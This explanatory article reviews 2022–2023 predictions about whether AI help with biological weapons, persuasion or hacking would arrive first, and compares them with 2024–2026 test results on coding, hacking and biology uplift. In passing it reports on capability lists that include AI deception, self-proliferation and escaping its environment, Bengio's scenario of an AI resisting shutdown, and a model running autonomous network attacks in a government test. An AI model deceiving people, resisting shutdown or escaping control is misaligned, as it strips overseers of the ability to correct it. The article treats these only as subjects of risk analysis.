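# Early predictions of which dangerous AI capability would arrive first, and how they fared

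## What it means for a dangerous capability to arrive first

People who study the risks of advanced AI try to predict which harmful things AI systems will become able to do, and in what order. The order matters because a government that expects engineered viruses first will spend on vaccines and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, while one that expects hacking first will spend on fixing software. In 2022 and 2023, prominent people in the field warned that help with biological weapons, or mass persuasion, would be among the first serious dangers. From 2024 to 2026, the fastest gains came in coding, hacking and long, unsupervised computer tasks.

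Whether the early warnings failed depends a good deal on what counts as arrival, which differs between biology and hacking. In biology, models could answer questions about lab work well before they could be shown to help anyone do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey with more than 100 contributors, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 could outscore 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that summer of whether such models helped novices in a real laboratory. Of the 77 novices with access to leading models, 5.2% completed the core steps of producing a virus, compared with 6.6% of the 76 who had only the internet.

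The gap between answering questions and doing the work is much narrower in hacking, because both happen on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to a network and told it to attack. The model on its own carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* (2026).

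### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests defining the most severe harms as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disruption of the political order on the scale of a war between states.

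Many impressive skills don't meet this definition. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why with an analogy in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Each harmful outcome lies behind a gate, and each would-be attacker has a ladder whose rungs are resources such as money, expertise, materials and access. A model adds some of the rungs. It may explain how to enrich uranium, but it doesn't supply the centrifuges. The capability becomes dangerous when the new rungs bring a particular attacker significantly closer to the gate, so the same model can be harmless in a novice's hands and dangerous in a well-equipped laboratory.

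Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful or dual-use task (one with both peaceful and harmful applications) with an AI system than with the tools they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses of the term. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, AISI applies the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no people. Two organisations can therefore both report "uplift" and have measured different things.

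An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Many of the tasks agents do well are verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the results automatically, for example by running tests on code. Safeguards are measures meant to keep a system from causing harm, such as filters that block questions about weapons. They matter when judging when a capability arrived, because a model may have an ability that its ordinary users cannot reach. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with such filters switched off.

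### Four measures of arrival

Someone who wants to put a date on a capability can choose among at least four events.

**A model passes a test.** This date often comes early because developers can rerun a finished test on every new model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert questions on troubleshooting virology laboratory work, the model Beam scored 52% against 21.1% for human experts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that companies could once cite scores below expert level as evidence that a model posed little biological risk. Once models outscore the experts, the test can no longer provide that evidence, but it doesn't show that the models are dangerous either. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict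 a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Tests can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them. Using better supporting software, outside testers have reportedly drawn more hacking ability out of some models than the tests before release had found.

**A developer declares a danger level reached.** The large developers have written safety frameworks that set capability levels which trigger extra safeguards. Developers make these declarations under uncertainty, and may make them before anyone has demonstrated the capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level requiring them, but could not rule it out.

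**People with AI do measurably better in a trial.** A randomized controlled trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, so a difference in results can be attributed to the AI. This comes closer to what people fear, but it is slow. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. The arrival date also depends on the task tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites both the laboratory result and a study of biology tasks done entirely at a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A trial also measures participants' skill with the model as well as the model's ability. METR reports that 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image, though pictures of a failing experiment might have helped.

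A trial of human uplift will also miss the most worrying case of hacking, in which an agent carries out the whole break-in and there is no person whose performance could improve.

**Harm occurs in the world.** Nobody disputes that this one matters, but it is the latest of the four and the hardest to interpret, because harm depends on who wants to cause it and how well the targets defend themselves. Even when the damage is plain, it can be hard to tell whether AI contributed. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded cyberattacks could reflect help from AI or simply better detection.

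An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose forecasters in 2030 are arguing about two hazards. One is crop blight, in which a model helps someone breed a fungus that ruins wheat. The other is invoice fraud, in which a model forges suppliers' bills well enough to rob large companies.

| Measure | Crop blight | Invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes an expert test | March 2031 | November 2031 |
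| A developer declares a danger level reached | June 2031 | Never: no framework has a level for fraud |
| A trial finds that people do better with AI | No effect by the end of 2033 | January 2032 |
| Serious harm occurs | None by the end of 2033 | April 2032 |

Blight leads in the first two rows because plant scientists had already written a good test and a cautious developer acted on the score. Fraud leads in the last two because it needs only an email account, whereas growing the fungus takes a greenhouse, patience and practical skill. A forecaster who wrote in 2030 that blight would come first can cite the first two rows, and a critic who agrees on every fact can still cite the last two.

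### Growing fastest, crossing the line, doing harm

Even people who have chosen a measure often fail to distinguish three claims: that one capability is growing fastest, that it will cross a danger threshold first, and that it will cause serious harm first.

A slower-growing ability can become dangerous first if it starts closer to its danger line. An ability that doubles every *d* months and must grow by a factor of *k* to reach its line gets there after *d* × log₂ *k* months. If an ability doubles every 4 months but starts 64-fold short of its line, it needs six doublings, or 24 months. An ability that doubles only once a year but starts at half the required level needs one doubling, or 12 months.

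Real growth does not fit the formula neatly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then substantially exceeded both trends. This growth is very fast, but *k* is still unknown. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) quotes AISI's caution that its evidence does not show when AI will reach specific thresholds or how it will perform against defended company systems.

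Growth in hacking and biology is also hard to compare because the two are measured in different units. AISI measures hacking by the length of the tasks, which can double indefinitely, while the virology test is scored as a percentage of correct answers, so a score of 52% can never double. Hacking may well be improving faster than biology, but it isn't possible to tell from these two measures.

After an AI crosses a capability threshold, harm still requires an attacker who wants the outcome, can supply the steps the AI cannot, and can get past safeguards and defences. In the CSIS picture, the height of a gate shows how hard an outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. Easy, modest harms will therefore tend to come before difficult, terrible ones, and which capability causes "serious harm" first can depend on the definition of serious. The invented fraudsters would easily be first if it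 meant a million dollars in losses, but they might never cause serious harm if it meant 100,000 deaths.

### What researchers were watching in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper from May 2023, gives a good picture of what specialists had in mind when many of the early predictions were made. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, listed nine dangerous capabilities.

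| Capability | What a model might do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and evade detection once inside |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods and keep track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape beliefs, and talk people into acts they would otherwise refuse |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain and use political influence |
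| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones, including biological ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or speed up the people who build them |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its environment, earn money and run copies of other AI systems |

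Shevlane and colleagues do not rank the nine capabilities or attach dates or probabilities to them, and they call the list "non-exhaustive". Cyber-offence is listed first, but the paper does not present the order as a forecast. The list therefore does not show that experts expected hacking, or weapons, to arrive first.

The listed capabilities would have been hard to rank anyway because they are of different kinds. Weapons acquisition is close to a harm in itself, while long-horizon planning makes several of the other capabilities more dangerous. A long intrusion into a company's network, for example, relies heavily on planning. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, with users, hired workers or other AI systems supplying some of those the model lacked. They also warned that models often display abilities their developers did not foresee.

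The list already included hacking and long autonomous work in 2023, so the field had not overlooked them. It put biological weapons in the same row as every other kind of weapon. Early testing covered a similarly wide range. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, OpenAI and outside testers had examined GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals, and Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. The field had identified capabilities to watch for but had not predicted their order, so it could not be wrong about which would arrive first.

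### What makes a prediction of order checkable

A prediction can be proved wrong only if it names a hazard, a deadline and a measure, and states an assumption about safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, came close to this standard in a survey of 77 forecasters and biology experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues describe one question about the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. It specifies the hazard, year and measure but makes no assumption about AI safeguards, and an accidental laboratory leak with no AI involved would count. Another question concerned a trial by Hong and colleagues with fixed models and tasks and no filters, so the forecast could be checked directly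 against the result. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but 5.2% did.

A prediction about which capability will arrive first must also judge both hazards by the same measure and at a comparable level of severity. "AI will help terrorists make viruses before it can take down a power grid" doesn't do this, because it compares help for a human with independent action by a machine. A checkable version might be that by the end of 2027, a randomized trial will find that novices using a model with its safeguards off complete the steps of making a virus at least twice as often as novices with only the internet, and no trial will by then have found an equal gain for novices attacking a company network. This version is clumsy, but it can be proved wrong. The result would hold only for the models tested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs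 uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 trial and found consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a repeat could well come out differently.

Forecasters most easily leave out their assumption about safeguards, which can determine whether a forecast is judged correct. A warning that a model will soon help people make weapons may prompt its developer to install filters, which may then prevent the harm. If the warning is judged only by whether harm occurred, it looks the same as a false alarm. If the forecaster had written "with safeguards removed", a trial could test the forecast without anyone being hurt.

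## What experts and governments predicted in 2022 and 2023

One prominent warning about biological weapons did state its assumption about safeguards, at least in writing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he divided the risks of AI into three periods. The short-term risks, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, came from systems that already existed or soon would. The medium term was two to three years away, or July 2025 to July 2026. He wrote that by then AI might be so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". The long-term risks, which he did not date, came from systems that act with little supervision.

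### Amodei's deadline for biology

Amodei based the medium-term warning on a private study and an extrapolation. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that can't be found on Google or in a textbook. For six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether the AI systems of the day could supply it. The systems managed some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei only outlined the results and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. This was understandable for a study of how to make weapons, but it meant outsiders couldn't check the findings he extrapolated from.

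The extrapolation began with computing. Amodei estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying three things: the number of chips that train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He put the growth in chip numbers at 2 to 5 times a year. Chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying his figures gives these limits:

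- At the slow end, 2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year, or 32 times over two years.
- At the fast end, 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year, or 8,000 times over three years.

The range is wide, but a bigger weakness is that neither figure is about biology. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November, explains that more computing power predictably makes a model better at guessing the next word of a text, and fairly predictably raises its average score across many tests. But nobody could reliably say in advance which specific abilities a larger model would gain. A model 32 times as powerful would very probably know more virology, but whether it would know enough to guide someone through making a weapon was a matter of judgement.

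Amodei concluded that there was a "substantial risk" that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He gave no probability, and a substantial risk might be 20% or 70%, so no single outcome could prove him wrong. His warning was also conditional on a lack of appropriate safeguards, and Anthropic had already added some to its own models. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which was run with filters off, is therefore a fairer test than the absence of attacks. It came at about the start of Amodei's window, but it tested only novices, and he had warned about a wider range of attackers.

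Amodei's prediction varied between his written testimony and his remarks at the hearing, so anyone scoring it has to choose a version. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), his opening statement repeated the extrapolation and the "substantial risk" but left out the condition about guardrails. Later in the hearing he said that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than what he had written. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written testimony beforehand, said that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away.

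Amodei does not place biology ahead of hacking in any of the versions. He listed "cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry, and especially biology" as the areas where he feared large-scale misuse, all within the same two to three years. Anthropic had studied biology in depth and only suspected that similar misuse was possible in the other areas. He did expect autonomy to come later, telling the senators that truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, though perhaps not by much. He noted that most AI systems in 2023 were "passive" and merely talked with their users. His forecast about autonomy matters for hacking because an AI system has to be good at acting without supervision to break into a network by itself.

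### Propaganda and the 2024 election

Amodei placed misinformation and propaganda in his first period, among the risks already present, and the other witnesses at the hearing also treated them as urgent. Blumenthal asked all three witnesses what immediate dangers they saw for the November 2024 presidential election. Amodei named deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video), propaganda and the use of AI to manipulate people.

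Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, worried about models that companies had released for anyone to download. Training such a model might cost a hundred million dollars, but adapting one to behave like an internet troll would cost very little. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, expected disinformation campaigns tailored to individual voters. He said someone could give a system everything a person had ever posted online, ask for disinformation to suit that person, and repeat this for a million people "before lunch".

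These warnings had a clear deadline, but none of the witnesses said how many people would see or believe the fakes, or whether the fakes would change any votes. Their warnings would fit either many synthetic videos that didn't affect the result or a single forgery that did.

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the following five years. Propaganda plays a large part in it, with AI tools for persuasion and censorship improving every year and the internet splitting into separate ideological territories. In January 2023 Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry and colleagues from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a paper on coordinated and usually covert efforts to change what a population believes or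 does. They argued that language models would make these operations cheaper, open them to more groups, and make the messages more varied and therefore harder to spot.

Disinformation written by people was already cheap, which weakened the argument from cost. The UK government touched on this objection in its discussion paper. A troll farm that can hire writers for very little saves little by replacing them with software. Personalised messages were a more serious concern because no troll farm could afford to study a million voters individually.

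### Bengio's list and the toxic molecules

Bengio gave the Senate a broader list of dangers and did not say which misuse would come first. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he described three scenarios:

- **Deliberate misuse.** Someone uses AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, write computer viruses that defeat existing defences, or run large disinformation campaigns. Bengio considered this "already a possibility with present systems".
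- **Unintended harm.** A system fails in rare circumstances or treats some groups of people worse than others, as when an algorithm for approving loans is biased. This was already happening often.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system with a goal that requires its own survival resists people who try to switch it off. Bengio thought this could emerge in "as little as a few years".

To support the point about misuse, he cited recent cases in which people without expert knowledge had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing dangerous pathogens, and others had got it to find weaknesses in software. He also cited a 2022 experiment that had alarmed many chemists. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They took a model that a small drug company used to invent medicines, which normally penalised molecules likely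 to be poisonous, and reversed the scoring so that it rewarded toxicity. In under six hours, the model produced about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

The team ran the experiment entirely on a computer and made none of the molecules. The experiment showed that a model could propose poisons, an early step in making a chemical weapon, but did not test how hard the later steps would be. The model was a specialised chemistry program with little in common with a chatbot. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that a tool for making medicines can also design poisons, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots would soon help amateurs make chemical weapons.

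Bengio's timeline was too vague to check. He expected AI with human-level abilities within a few years to a couple of decades, and when Blumenthal raised the prospect of superhuman AI, he answered that research is "impossible to predict". He was most worried about the early end of that range, around five years, because governments would need longer than that to prepare. His case for precautions needed only a plausible early date, which is too little to forecast which hazard will come first.

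### Altman on persuasion

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the period's best-known claim about persuasion. He posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and warned of "some very strange outcomes". He gave no reasons in the post and no date by which he expected this to happen. The post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, drew 3.7 million views. The Fox News article *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported that AI could "eventually" acquire the skill, a reading that would be very hard to refute.

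The post makes only a modest claim about order, because Altman compares persuasion with superhuman general intelligence, which by definition includes nearly every other mental skill and so can hardly come before them. Computers, for example, were superhuman at chess decades ago, long before they could hold a conversation. Altman did not say that persuasion would arrive before hacking or help with biological weapons. His prediction would be clearly wrong only if AI reached superhuman general intelligence without already having been superhuman at persuasion for some time.

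"Superhuman" is also hard to define for a skill like persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives a rough scale from the median person to the median professional, then the best humans, and finally abilities beyond any human. The professionals include salespeople, marketers and diplomats, whose work is rather different. Linch treats persuasion as a loose family of abilities, including deception, building relationships and shifting the views of whole populations, and considers it much less well understood than AI's abilities in hacking or mathematics.

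Because the prediction is vague, people can declare it fulfilled on quite different evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that 2025 proved Altman right. Much of its evidence concerns people who became emotionally dependent on chatbots, people whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged, and lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. These serious harms may be the "strange outcomes" he had in mind, but a chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees can do great damage to a vulnerable person without being more persuasive than a skilled human.

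Altman has since moved towards worrying about AI's unintended influence on people. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he was most unsettled by the small cultural shifts that follow when millions of people talk to the same system every day. ChatGPT's frequent use of em dashes, for example, had already spread into human writing. A month later, he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that most people who think about AI safety fear either bad people using AI or an AI that deliberately seizes power. He found it "much scarier" that the whole world might talk to one model that subtly convinces people of something without anyone intending it.

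Cowen replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. The newer worry would be harder to test than the claim in the 2023 post. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot wins an argument, but if everybody uses the same few models, there is no comparison group to show how opinion would have changed without them.

### The British assessment to 2025

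In October 2023, the British government published a more careful set of predictions, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The assessors drew on research, expert opinion and intelligence reports, left out military uses, and deliberately looked only a short way ahead. They also attached percentages to their verbal probabilities, so readers can see how confident they were.

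| What the assessors expected | Their term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as everyone else | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Reliance on physical supply chains still hinders sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Threats emerge that nobody has anticipated | Almost certain | 95–100% |

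The UK government's 2023 paper "Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025" ranked digital risks as both the most likely to appear and the most damaging up to 2025. It predicted that risks to politics and society would grow to be as significant as digital ones, and that physical risks would probably rise as companies built AI into infrastructure and other physical systems.

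"Digital" risks included fraud, scams, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse as well as cyber-attacks, so this was only partly a forecast that hacking would lead. A wave of voice-cloning scams would have borne out the ranking even if AI had made no progress at breaking into computers. The assessors expected AI to help hackers mainly with tailored phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and with copying existing malware. They judged experiments in finding new software weaknesses and evading detection to be much less mature, and thought criminals were less likely to succeed in creating novel malware.

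The word "unlikely" in the first row is easy to misread, because on the British scale it means a chance of between a quarter and about a third. A government that took those odds seriously would have prepared for automated hacking. The assessment does not define full automation, so it is unclear whether an attack would count if a person picked the target and an AI did everything else. "By 2025" is also ambiguous, because the assessment elsewhere refers to the next 18 months, which would have ended in April 2025, well before the end of the year.

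The assessors accepted that generative AI could gather information for people planning chemical, biological or radiological attacks. But they said an attacker would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to write down. They added that these barriers had been falling and that AI could make them fall faster.

Someone could have believed both the British assessment and Amodei's testimony, although the assessment may seem more sceptical about biology. Amodei wrote about the knowledge that AI might supply, while the British wrote about the obstacles that would remain afterwards. They hardly disagree about dates, since the British assessment only covers the period to 2025 and the period Amodei gave begins in the middle of that year.

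### Others who expected hacking

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, came closest to naming coding and hacking as the leading abilities. In his June 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, he tried to predict what models would be like in 2030 from trends in computing power, data and test scores. He expected them to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and potentially at protein engineering. He also expected developers to be able to run enormous numbers of copies at once, each working faster than a person. The copies matter a great deal for hacking because many of them can share the work of searching software for weaknesses.

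Steinhardt's essay is easier to check than Altman's post because it gives a date and names particular skills. It still doesn't predict the order in which those skills would arrive, and a model that reached all of them in 2029 would match its prediction. It is mainly useful here as evidence that someone following trends in 2023 could anticipate AI's coding and hacking skills.

Others expected AI to carry out attacks by itself but did not say when. The UK government wrote in its discussion paper that future systems might conduct cyber-attacks autonomously. At the Senate hearing, Russell proposed a compulsory off-switch for any AI system that broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted regulators to recall any system that helped terrorists build biological weapons.

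### Why biology and persuasion looked close

The models of 2023 were much better at producing text than at taking actions. In its discussion paper, the UK government wrote that they could hold long, fluent conversations, score highly in school and undergraduate exams, and write plausible news articles and working code. In an earlier test by GPT-3's developers, people correctly distinguished the model's articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

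The best-known AI agent, however, was AutoGPT, a program that asked a language model to make a plan and then carry it out. The discussion paper reports that such agents "struggle to perform most tasks" because they get stuck in loops, cannot correct themselves or fail at a crucial step. Models also lost track during long tasks. The paper attributes this partly to how little text a model could take in at once and partly to a shortage of examples of long tasks to train on.

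Given these strengths and weaknesses, it was reasonable to ask which harms need only words. Persuasion is the obvious case because it can be done entirely through text. In one study that the British paper cites, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model whose suggestions favoured one side, and afterwards they were considerably more likely to take that side themselves. Biological weapons seemed to fit too, if a lack of expertise is what keeps most people from making them. A model could answer questions while a human did the lab work. Amodei's argument depends on this account, and he described scarce expertise as one of the things protecting the public from attack.

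A serious intrusion into a company's network requires the attacker to explore an unfamiliar system, try things, notice what failed and change course, often over many steps. An agent that got stuck in loops could not do that. The parts of hacking that AI did seem close to doing were writing tasks, such as producing a convincing phishing email, and the British assessors emphasised these.

At the time, there was reason to doubt that chatbots would help attackers as much as their exam results suggested, because a lack of tacit skill and equipment may hold attackers back more than missing facts do. The UK government also pointed out that studies had not yet compared chatbots with ordinary web search, so nobody knew how much they added. The same discussion paper said that better memory, more training data on long tasks and better supporting software might fix agents' failings. It gave no date,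 but these possible fixes were grounds to expect that AI's ability to act would catch up with its ability to talk.

People had recently misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities in another field. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) reported that Altman had admitted creativity had been "easier for AI than people thought". The article appeared a week before Altman's post about persuasion.

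Biology drew attention partly because the potential harm was so severe. Amodei told the senators that he was concentrating on the medium-term risks because of their "imminence and severity". A pandemic could kill millions, so even a modest chance of one deserves attention, whereas a hacking tool that arrived a year earlier might do far less damage. Many warnings of the period were about both how soon a harm might occur and how bad it would be, so reading them purely as forecasts of timing overstates the number of predictions about order.

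### How much agreement there was

The main statements line up as follows.

| Source | Expected earlier | Expected later | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Misinformation, then large-scale misuse, especially of biology | Highly autonomous systems | July 2025 to July 2026 for misuse |
| Bengio | Misuse of several kinds, unranked | Loss of control | A few years at the earliest |
| Altman | Superhuman persuasion | Superhuman general intelligence | None |
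| UK government | Digital risks | Political risks of equal weight | 2025 |
| Steinhardt | Superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics, unranked | No order given | 2030 |

The closest thing to a consensus was that AI would soon produce a lot of false or manipulative material. Amodei and the British government both said so, and nobody at the Senate hearing disputed it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Some 86% thought the easy spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The question measured concern rather than timing, so the figures don't show which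 danger the researchers expected first.

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised concerns about biological risk similar to Amodei's with the Senate in March 2023, and Amodei said that the officials he briefed found his results "disquieting". But the UK government reported that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to that risk.

UK government officials also consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a report on the longer term. The officials were confident that models would improve, but wrote that it was "not clear which capabilities will be developed and when". Experts' estimates for the first artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most mental work, ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. The officials also cautioned that AI companies benefit when people believe their products are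 powerful, and that this very probably influences what the companies' leaders say. This is a reason to treat Amodei's and Altman's claims with caution, though it does not show that either was wrong.

One of the annex's five scenarios for 2030 contains a full sequence of dangers. Serious misinformation campaigns come in the mid-2020s. After a breakthrough in autonomous agents late in the decade, AI-based attacks on infrastructure and public services become much more frequent and severe, and in 2030 intelligence services begin to notice terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with the same tools. The officials said the scenarios were not predictions, and the other four unfold differently.

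## Test scores in coding, hacking and biology

In 2023, AI models could pass exams but usually failed at tasks that took many steps. Test results since then partly support the early warnings about biology. Models outscored experts on biology questions in early 2024, when they could still do little hacking by themselves. Their coding and hacking then improved very quickly, and by November 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week.

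### Coding and long tasks

SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, measures whether a model can fix reported bugs in real Python projects. The model is given a project's code and a bug report, and it scores only if the project's own tests pass after its fix. When researchers released SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the bugs. Developers later switched to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked for errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the best score on that version as 71.7% around the end of 2024 and 80.9% a year later.

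There was little room for a gain of more than nine points that year. Epoch AI thinks that 5 to 10% of the questions are probably flawed, and all the models it has run have together solved only 87% of the problems. OSWorld, a test of simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document, had far more room for improvement, and its best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over the same year.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares newer models on Epoch AI's index of software engineering tests, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 164. The scores can be used to rank the two models, but points on the index have no everyday meaning.

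*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced a measure with clearer units. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task:

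chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Performance is also much more uneven than the curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

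Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. At the 2025 rate, the horizon grows about 6.5-fold in a year.

By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too short for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled a little over four times since GPT-5 came out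 in August 2025, though the change of tasks makes the two models' figures hard to compare exactly.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

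A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

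METR's original tasks were also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its researchers judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style figures from a general index of AI ability, which may account for some of the gap, but a gap that large is still a good reason not to read "a week" as a week of ordinary office work.

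Progress has continued on tasks that a computer can check. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at such tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and one test in which the AI had to train a small language model quickly.

### Hacking

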